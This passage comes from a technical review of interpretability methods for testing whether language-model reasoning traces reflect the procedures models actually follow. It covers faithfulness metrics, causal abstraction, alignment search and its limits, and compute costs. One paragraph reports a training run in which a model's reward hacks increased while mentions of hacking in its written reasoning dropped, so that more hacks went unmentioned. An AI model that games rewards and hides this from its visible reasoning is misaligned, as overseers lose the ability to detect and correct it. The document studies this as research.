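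XOR gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise, so B XOR B is always 0, and B XOR NOT B is always 1. The first three shortcuts all contain a part with a constant value, but the last does not. We would expect this pattern if the model computes the constant internally and then uses it, but also if the model recognizes a removable part and copies the other variable without representing a 0 or a 1.

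A swap could test this too. The base is A XOR (B XOR B), which simplifies to A, and the source is D AND (C XOR NOT C), which simplifies to D. If the activations hold the constant, replacing the base's 0 with the source's 1 gives A XOR 1, which is NOT A. A model that only copies the other variable has no constant to replace, so it should answer A, or D if the swap carries over the whole result. The experimenter would again have to check that the swap does not just carry over the expression C XOR NOT C.

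### Rising accuracy with idle text

In the grammar, the network needs the text because it cannot contract a long word all at once. In other tasks, reinforcement learning can improve the answers without making them depend on the trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied this with two measures in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

The first, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), is based on truncation. For a trace of T tokens, let p_k be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it has to answer after the first k tokens. Then:

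CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here, each distribution has only two outcomes, "this answer" and "any other answer". If the answer is equally likely throughout the trace, CIR is 0. With base-2 logarithms, CIR is 0.36 if the answer's probability jumps from 5% to 95% halfway through.

The second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the trace determines the answer for another model. Yu and colleagues remove the answer from the trace and ask GPT-4o-mini to work out the answer, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the model gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. They call this test lenient because a trace can pass even if it omits some necessary steps.

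One study trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 reasoning tasks with automatic scoring. During training, CIR fell in 19 tasks and SR in 17, and 18 tasks ended with a CIR below 0.1. In one task, which requires applying a series of operations to a matrix, the model's accuracy improved, but its traces turned into vague plans without intermediate matrices. CIR increased on Countdown, which makes it a better choice for studying written strategies.

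A model can have a low CIR even if it uses its trace. For example, if the probability of the answer jumps from 5% to 95% after the first tenth of the trace, the reasoning was decisive, but CIR is only 0.07. Another experiment by Yu and colleagues makes this explanation less likely for most of their low scores. They trained the model again on the same tasks, but had it answer immediately. In tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5 percentage points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. In the remaining tasks, it was 18 points more accurate.

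When the trace does not affect the answer, a high-level model built from its sentences does not explain the answer, even if the sentences are sensible. The network may still follow a procedure with several steps, but it must carry them out in its activations. Experimenters can therefore truncate the trace as a quick first check before they define variables on the text. However, CIR, like the importance scores from resampling, does not measure abstraction.

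Training can also make the text matter more. On eight tasks with very low scores, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate traces from o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, without showing it the answers. With 64 such traces, CIR reached about 0.4 by the end of reinforcement learning, versus about 0.05 without them. The same reward can therefore produce a written or an unwritten strategy, depending on where the training starts. Adding CIR or SR to the reward also raised both measures, while accuracy stayed about the same.

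Training can also weaken the link between a model's written reasoning and its decisions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). To estimate what happens when training puts direct pressure on written reasoning, Google searched an existing small run, which was not part of any production model, for reward hacks that earn a reward without doing the task as intended. Over the course of training, signs of hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

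If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became only about 10% less common. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, words about hacking stayed about as frequent throughout, so the pressure on the reasoning is a likely cause of the drop.

Suppose a high-level model has a variable for whether the language model decides to hack its reward, and the translation τ reads its value from the trace. At the start of this run, τ would have missed about one hack in nine, and by the end more than one in three. The high-level model would seem to fit worse as training went on, even if the language model kept making its decisions in the same way. In the grammar, the text became shorter because valid steps replaced longer sequences of steps. In Google's run, part of the text disappeared although the behavior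 it described became more common. An experimenter comparing checkpoints has to retest τ at each one, for example by checking it against the solutions.

### New procedures or new proportions

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning builds new procedures or makes existing ones more frequent, a debate Abdulsalam and colleagues summarize. Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning often raises the chance of solving a problem in a few samples but does not expand the set of problems a model can solve in many samples. In the same year, *ProRL* reported that longer training does expand this set, and Lifan Yuan and colleagues reported the same for tasks that combine known skills.

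The grammar experiment supports the second view, at least for whole solutions. At levels 4 and 5, the original network failed all 1,024 attempts at each of 32 problems, so its average success rate was very probably below 1 in 10,000. But training did not include those levels, so the network never had to solve them by chance. It only had to write some macro steps by chance on easier problems, which training could then make more frequent.

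A more direct measurement would be the probability that the original network assigns to the step bae→a given "bae". The experimenter can calculate this from the network's next-token probabilities without sampling. It will not be exactly zero, because a language model assigns every token some probability. However, Abdulsalam and colleagues sampled only from the five most likely tokens during reinforcement learning, so a macro step that needed a less likely token could not occur until other updates had moved that token into the top five.

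Abdulsalam and colleagues also varied the original network's training data. In some datasets, contractions tended to follow one another in chains, and in others they were more scattered. With few chains, the network never reliably developed macro steps. A control with fewer chains but as many contractions as one of the successful settings also failed. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from weak ingredients already present in the original network.

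Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, come closer to the first view. They tried to reproduce a reasoning model by steering the base model it came from. First, they sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's traces into 5 to 15 categories according to its activations. For each category, they trained a vector that makes the base model reason in that way. The combined system then works as follows:

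1. Both models predict the next token.
2. If they agree, the system writes that token.
3. If they disagree, the reasoning model's activations determine a category.
4. The system adds that category's vector to the base model's activations, and the base model writes the token.

Venhoff and colleagues measured how much of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model the combined system closed. On three sets of mathematics problems, it closed about 76% of the gap on average for four reasoning models trained only with reinforcement learning, while steering just 5–12% of tokens. For four models trained to imitate the traces of DeepSeek-R1, it closed about 11%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, whereas imitation adds new ones.

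The 76% is good evidence that the base models could already perform most of the required moves. But the reasoning model ran at every token and determined when to steer and in which direction. In policy terms, the base model supplied the moves and the reasoning model supplied Pick. A new Pick is a new strategy even if every move is old, so the result does not show that reinforcement learning makes only small changes in frequency. The 11% is harder to interpret because the system may fail either when the base model lacks a mechanism or when the vectors miss one it has.

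The backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues derived from the base model made only the reasoning model backtrack. Training may have kept an old representation and added a mechanism that uses it, although the reasoning model they studied was trained by imitation rather than reinforcement learning.

Whether a procedure counts as new thus depends partly on which variables we use to describe it. The step bae→a is new as a written move, but the network may have produced it by combining two contractions it already knew. Applying the same causal abstraction test before and after reinforcement learning could separate these possibilities. The experimenter gives both networks the same text, up to the point where a macro step has to name its result, and performs the swap of the skipped letter in both. The result would bear on the debate as follows:

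| Before training | After training | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| swap gives d | swap gives d | the network could already combine the steps, and training made it do so more often |
| swap does not give d | swap gives d | training built the combined computation |
| either result | network writes a correctly, but swap does not give d | training may have built a direct link from "bae" to a |

For the first row, it would also help to learn the subspace for the skipped letter in the original network and use it unchanged in the trained one. If it still works, the two networks probably share a mechanism. If only a newly learned subspace works, training may have moved or rebuilt the mechanism.

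The rule for choosing moves must be compared separately. The experimenter can start the original and trained networks from the same states, record how often each takes a macro step, and then swap activations between states that call for different moves. For example, the trained network might take macro steps only when the remaining word is too long for primitive steps. If swapping an internal estimate of that length changes the choice in the trained network but not in the original one, reinforcement learning has added a variable to the policy. If the swap changes the choice in both networks and only the frequencies differ, the re-weighting view is right about the choice of moves, even if the macro steps are new.

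## Limits on scale and on what a match proves

In most of the tests so far, including the proposed swap of a skipped letter, a high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) counts as evidence that a network follows a procedure. The strength of that evidence depends on how freely the experimenter could choose the alignment.

### Why any network can match any algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) considers only rotations of the activations, but the theory permits any reversible map, however complicated. With that much freedom, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove, a match tells us nothing. As far as interchange interventions can show, every algorithm that solves a task is then an abstraction of every network that solves it, provided that five conditions hold:

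1. The task has countably many inputs, which is true of all finite texts.
2. At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
3. At every layer, some activations exist that would produce each possible output.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets its own neuron, in an order that fits the layers, and every layer has a neuron to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

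In the adder from the first section, the second condition means that the activations at a layer determine the input, say (1, 2, 3). A complicated enough map can recover that input, compute a + b = 3 itself, and put the result in one coordinate. The experimenter then replaces the 3 with 11, from the source (4, 7, 9). The third condition guarantees that some activation vector makes the network output 14. The map can assign that vector to the new coordinates, so undoing the map produces it. Another map can do the same for b + c and make the network output 17. The same network then scores 100% for both orders of addition because the maps compute the intermediate sums.

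The theorem guarantees that such maps exist, but not that anyone can learn them from limited data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity, the most flexible being small reversible neural networks. The first task was to decide whether two pairs are both equal or both unequal. With rotations, IIA dropped sharply in the third layer of a trained network, but with a flexible map it was nearly perfect in all three layers. A flexible map also reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

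They then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. The proposed algorithm finds which name is repeated as the giver, then outputs the other one. With flexible maps, it matched untrained models of every size perfectly. The two smallest models never learn the task, but the algorithm could still match them after training, though less accurately.

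The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training, while the score for rotations roughly followed the model's accuracy. An experimenter who used a map this flexible to compare a reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning could therefore miss a change in its mechanism.

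### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues recommend restricting the map to rotations if there is reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, but they know of no principled way to choose the right amount of flexibility in general. A map that is too simple misses variables that the network uses, and one that is too flexible finds variables that the network does not use.

Researchers disagree about how often simple maps miss something. Geiger and colleagues, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, know of no causal variable that a large pretrained language model stores nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols that way. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix. These positions may be compatible, since a helix can lie within a small linear subspace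 that a rotation can isolate.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They compare it with arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if the rules are loose enough. They keep a minimal notion of implementation, because even a contrived map gives the experimenter real control over the network. But they think an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, on variants of the task, or after more training.

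Some evidence suggests that this requirement can expose contrived maps. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible map on names that weren't used in training, its IIA was low. Geiger and colleagues point to other work in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would handle changed versions of a task, such as one with prices in another currency.

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model in which one activation direction separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and another controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". The model never uses gender to choose the verb, but a map that links the two directions makes it seem to, because swapping in a value from a sentence about a woman changes "is" to "are". This example resembles the dormant pathway described by Makelov and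 colleagues, except that the model normally uses the second direction.

In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, DAS found such features with linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The same could happen in Countdown. If one direction separates even targets from odd ones and another makes the model write "yes", a search could combine the two directions and produce evidence for the rule "accept the candidate if the target is even".

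### Choosing positions adds freedom

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several alignments may work even for a fixed network and a fixed algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. A constructive abstraction would show this, but free-form traces usually don't allow one. Without one, the rule that picks positions in each run can do part of the computation.

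Take the absurd procedure "accept an attempt if the puzzle's first number is odd". Suppose the comma before each verdict really does carry that verdict, and every source trace contains some failed attempts followed by a success. The experimenter could use this rule to pick a position in the source:

- If the first number is odd, take the comma before the last verdict, which carries "yes".
- If it is even, take the comma before the first verdict, which carries "no".

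Copying the activations from the position the rule picks into a base run makes the model write "yes" exactly when the absurd procedure predicts it. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore approach 100% without a complicated map, even though only the rule for picking positions checked whether the number was odd.

A rule can also succeed by luck. Suppose a patch at an irrelevant position gives the predicted output 2% of the time. If the experimenter tries 200 positions in each run and keeps the best, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%, assuming the positions are independent. Fixing the rule in advance avoids this.

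### Controls that catch different errors

No single control catches all of these problems:

| Control | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New traces with other numbers, wordings and lengths | a map that memorized its training examples | the odd-number rule, which works on new traces too |
| The same network with random weights | a map that solves the task itself | the odd-number rule, which needs a network that writes verdicts |
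| Rival algorithms, including absurd ones | a search that can fit almost anything | a better algorithm that nobody has proposed |

A network with random weights can't write a sensible trace, so the experimenter can give it traces from the trained network and score only the next token. Sutter and colleagues note that even standard methods sometimes do better than chance on random networks, so the experimenter also needs to measure the random network's score rather than assume it is at chance.

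The search for a match to each rival algorithm should use the same data, the same kind of map and the same freedom to pick positions as the search for the proposed algorithm. A score of 92% for "stop when the value equals the target" would be impressive if the odd-number procedure scored 50%, but not if that procedure scored 90%. The rivals should also include plausible procedures, such as one that checks every successful candidate twice.

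### What the final answer leaves out

The definition of causal abstraction compares complete states of the high-level model, but Muratore and Mathis (2026) point out in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* that IIA uses only that model's output after the intervention. For a long trace, this can make a procedure look worse or better than it is.

Suppose an experimenter changes the Countdown trace to "3+5=8, 8×7=26", where the target is 26. The procedure predicts the verdict "yes", no second candidate and the answer (3+5)×7. Three models might continue as follows:

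| Continuation | First verdict | Second candidate | Answer | Predictions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes", then stops | yes | blank | (3+5)×7 | 3 of 3 |
| "yes, wait, 8×7 is 56", then searches on | yes | 3×7+5 | 3×7+5 | 1 of 3 |
| "no", then searches on | no | 3×7+5 | 3×7+5 | 0 of 3 |

The second and third models both score 0 on IIA. But the second model reached its first verdict as predicted and then corrected itself, so its procedure may need only one more check. The edit may also have caused that check, as it seems to have done in the addition traces.

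A score can also be too high when the procedure predicts no change, as with some of the edits by Zhu and colleagues, because a model that ignores the edit passes. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the RAVEL benchmark, which addresses this problem by separately reporting the share of swaps that change a fact when they should and the share that leave a fact alone when they should. A model that ignores every swap gets 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Lucky guesses can also raise scores on multiple-choice questions. If a swap disrupts a model so that it picks one of four options at random, its answer still matches a quarter of the time.

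These are reasons to score the intermediate variables too. The simplest way is to count how many of them match the prediction, as in the table. But one early mismatch can make every later variable count as wrong. If a procedure predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets 20 successive steps all right only 36% of the time.

A more informative score compares each variable with what its mechanism predicts from the values that actually came before it. For the second model in the table, the first verdict passes and the second candidate fails, because a "yes" should have ended the search. This locates the error in the stopping rule. But the model generated the later values itself, so these comparisons are partly observational, and something earlier in the trace could have influenced both the verdict and the decision to continue. Once a link looks wrong,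 the experimenter should intervene on it directly.

### The cost of testing a trace

Take a trace of 5,000 tokens, divided into 200 sentences, and generate 100 rollouts from each sentence. On average, half the trace remains to be written, which gives:

200 sentences × 100 rollouts × 2,500 tokens = 50 million tokens

If a server generates 5,000 tokens per second, this takes just under three hours. To find out whether two sentences carry copies of the same plan, however, the experimenter has to change them together. There are 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 pairs. The model has to regenerate the text from the earlier of the two edits, after which two thirds of the trace remains on average:

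19,900 pairs × 100 rollouts × 3,333 tokens ≈ 6.6 billion tokens

The same server would need about 15 days for this one trace. Groups of three sentences would take about 490 billion tokens, or more than three years.

Intervening on activations also means choosing a layer. A network with 32 layers has 160,000 combinations of layer and position in this trace, and 100 rollouts from each would take about 40 billion tokens. That would test only one swap per location, without searching for the right subspace.

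Reducing the standard error of a difference in accuracy from about 7 percentage points to 2.5 takes 800 rollouts per condition instead of 100. Testing single sentences then takes 400 million tokens instead of 50 million.

The choice of inputs multiplies the work again, even for toy tasks. If each of the four places in the task with two pairs can hold one of three symbols, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible inputs and 81² = 6,561 ways to choose a base and a source. If two variables take their values from two different sources, there are 81³ = 531,441 combinations. Countdown with three numbers from 1 to 100 has a million ordered inputs and a trillion base-source pairs, not counting the choice of target.

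Experimenters therefore have to sample, and the score depends on how they do it. In *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods for language models, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) warn that careless sampling can leave out the most important cases. In Countdown, a randomly chosen wrong value will seldom equal the target, so random edits would rarely test the rule for stopping.

Approximations can help. Part of MIB compares methods for finding the connections in a network that matter for a task. Testing each connection exactly takes so long that Mueller and colleagues could do it only for some of the smaller models. They score each method by how far the behavior of the connections it selects is from that of the full network, with 0 as a perfect result. On the same task, the exact method scored 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5, where the best approximation scored 0.01. Mueller and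 colleagues suggest that the exact method may have done worse because it ran so slowly that they had to use fewer examples. AttriCoT offers an estimate for sentences in a trace that also takes little compute, but it estimates their importance rather than testing an abstraction.

Using the high-level model to choose the interventions can save even more. To test whether a failed check leads to a new candidate, the experimenter needs to intervene only on verdicts and can stop each rollout once the next candidate appears. With 20 verdicts, 100 rollouts each and 50 tokens per rollout, the test takes 100,000 tokens instead of 50 million. The experimenter could then run a few complete rollouts to find out whether changing a verdict also affects the final answer, which the shorter rollouts can't show.

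### Writing the algorithm in advance

This saving depends on having a high-level model, and most methods require one from the start. For the second part of MIB, Mueller and colleagues wrote a small algorithm for each task and tested how well various methods could locate its variables. For two-digit addition, the variable was the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32.

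DAS was the best method overall. Its IIA on Llama-3.1 8B, at the best layer, compares as follows with that of swapping the whole activation vector:

| Variable | DAS | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|
| Answer to a simple multiple-choice question | 100% | 100% |
| Position of the correct option in that question | 91% | 68% |
| Position of the correct option in a science question | 84% | 72% |
| Country of a city | 64% | 53% |
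| Carry in two-digit addition | 65% | 45% |

On Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model, the results for the carry were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it nonlinearly. Even a higher score would not have settled whether the carry was real, because of the parasite features in two-digit addition. In a reasoning trace, a model may write the carry down, which makes it easier to find, but the same uncertainty applies to anything it leaves unwritten.

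These experiments also used short prompts and hand-picked positions. For the multiple-choice questions, Mueller and colleagues searched only the last token and the letter of the correct option. Searching all 160,000 combinations of layer and position in the long trace would take 111 days at one minute of training each.

Sun and colleagues' HyperDAS automates the choice of positions. A second neural network receives a description such as "the country of a city" and reads the activations of both runs. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving a base token unchanged, and constructs the subspace to swap. It can blend several pairings during training but must match tokens one to one during testing. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", it pairs the last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and the swap makes the model answer "France".

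HyperDAS achieved the best results on RAVEL at the time, using Llama3-8B. Applying it to reasoning traces would solve the problem that the k-th attempt has no fixed position. But two traces of 5,000 tokens each have 25 million possible pairs of token positions, and a network that reads both runs before choosing among them has the kind of freedom that made the odd-number rule succeed. Sun and colleagues worry that such a powerful method could inject information instead of finding it, and they designed the architecture, training and evaluation with this in mind. Testing the rival algorithms would be an especially important control for reasoning traces.

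### Replacing the algorithm with a list of answers

With HyperDAS, the experimenter must still specify the right answer after each swap. Muratore and Mathis require only a list of possible answers and a rule for how a swap should change their probabilities. The experimenter doesn't have to describe how the model finds the correct option. In one example, the base question asks about the color of coconuts and has four options labeled X, C, P and A, with brown second. The source question's options are labeled K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. The rule is that the base should take on the source's probabilities, position by position. If D is the most probable answer in the source run, the base run's answer should switch from C to A.

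The probabilities come from the model under study, so the method doesn't need correct answers. A low total probability for the listed answers means the list leaves out much of what the model might say. If the model gives one label 0.70 and the other three 0.05 each, the total is 0.85, so the list covers most of the model's probability.

On MIB, this method performed about as well as DAS with the same data and training time. It did worse on RAVEL, where the model's own probabilities were less decisive. Muratore and Mathis also applied it to science questions, which no short algorithm can answer. After a swap, Gemma-2 2B gave the source run's answer in 94.8% of 589 test pairs. In the 111 pairs where the source run's answer was wrong, the model still gave that answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. Reproducing wrong answers is useful for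 studying reasoning traces, where a model may write that 40 − 14 − 20 is −10 and continue from that error.

The method seems able to handle single steps of a trace easily. In the Countdown model that Lee and colleagues studied, every verdict begins with "not" or "this", so these two words could form the list. Another list could hold the operations that might begin the next candidate. Both tests need only the next few tokens and don't require a full search algorithm.

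Training on the final answer is much harder. The method trains its subspace on the probabilities of the listed answers. The network outputs these directly when the answer comes next, but if the answer comes thousands of sampled tokens later, the experimenter can only estimate them from rollouts. One of the training runs by Muratore and Mathis used 544 updates. With one pair of traces per update and 100 rollouts of 2,500 tokens per pair, a run of that length would require 136 million tokens for one location. The usual gradient method also does not work through sampled tokens.

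A list of answers also captures little of a strategy. Swapping "not" for "this" can locate a verdict, but the link from a failed check to a new candidate is a further mechanism. The experimenter could write another list and rule for that link and for the one after it, but together these would amount to a high-level model. The method therefore reduces what one must know to locate a variable, but testing the whole procedure still requires specifying its mechanisms. Muratore and Mathis acknowledge that some variables are hard to express as a list, and that a successful subspace may not be unique or may act through an unrelated pathway.

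### Finding candidate variables in many traces

Researchers who don't know which variables to propose can look for candidates in the traces. In global chain-of-thought analysis, they generate many traces for one prompt and look for patterns across them. They cut the traces into short pieces and group the pieces that mean the same thing, so that each trace becomes a path through the groups. Generating 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens each takes 5 million tokens, a tenth of the number needed to resample every sentence in one trace.

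If a program merges any two pieces that look similar, a group can grow through a chain of small differences until it contains unrelated ideas. The program can reduce this risk by requiring each piece to resemble every other piece in its group. Even then, results that differ by one digit may end up in the same group, as with the similarity measure that Bogdan and colleagues used.

For strategies, broader groups may be more useful. In the earlier problem of how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has, one strategy is to convert the number to decimal and compare it with powers of two. Another is to count four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit, which gives 20, and subtract one for the leading zero. A language model can read a sample of traces, list such strategies and suggest phrases that identify them. A program can then label the remaining traces and record where a trace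 switches strategies.

This suggests a high-level variable for the current strategy, with one copy per stage of the trace. The paths also suggest a mechanism, such as "after finding an answer with one strategy, check it with the other". But they only show which strategies tend to follow which. The model might switch because it has found an answer, or it might write a check after a certain amount of text whether or not it has found one.

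Interventions can separate these explanations. When the model has just found an answer, the experimenter can resample until the model writes something else, then compare how often a switch follows in each case. The experimenter can also swap pieces within a group to check whether they have the same effect.

The groups should be tested on different traces from the ones used to find them, because a procedure fitted to one set of traces will tend to match that set. New prompts are a harder test than new traces for the same prompt. The two strategies for counting binary digits have no direct counterpart in Countdown, but "check an answer with a second method" could apply to both tasks.
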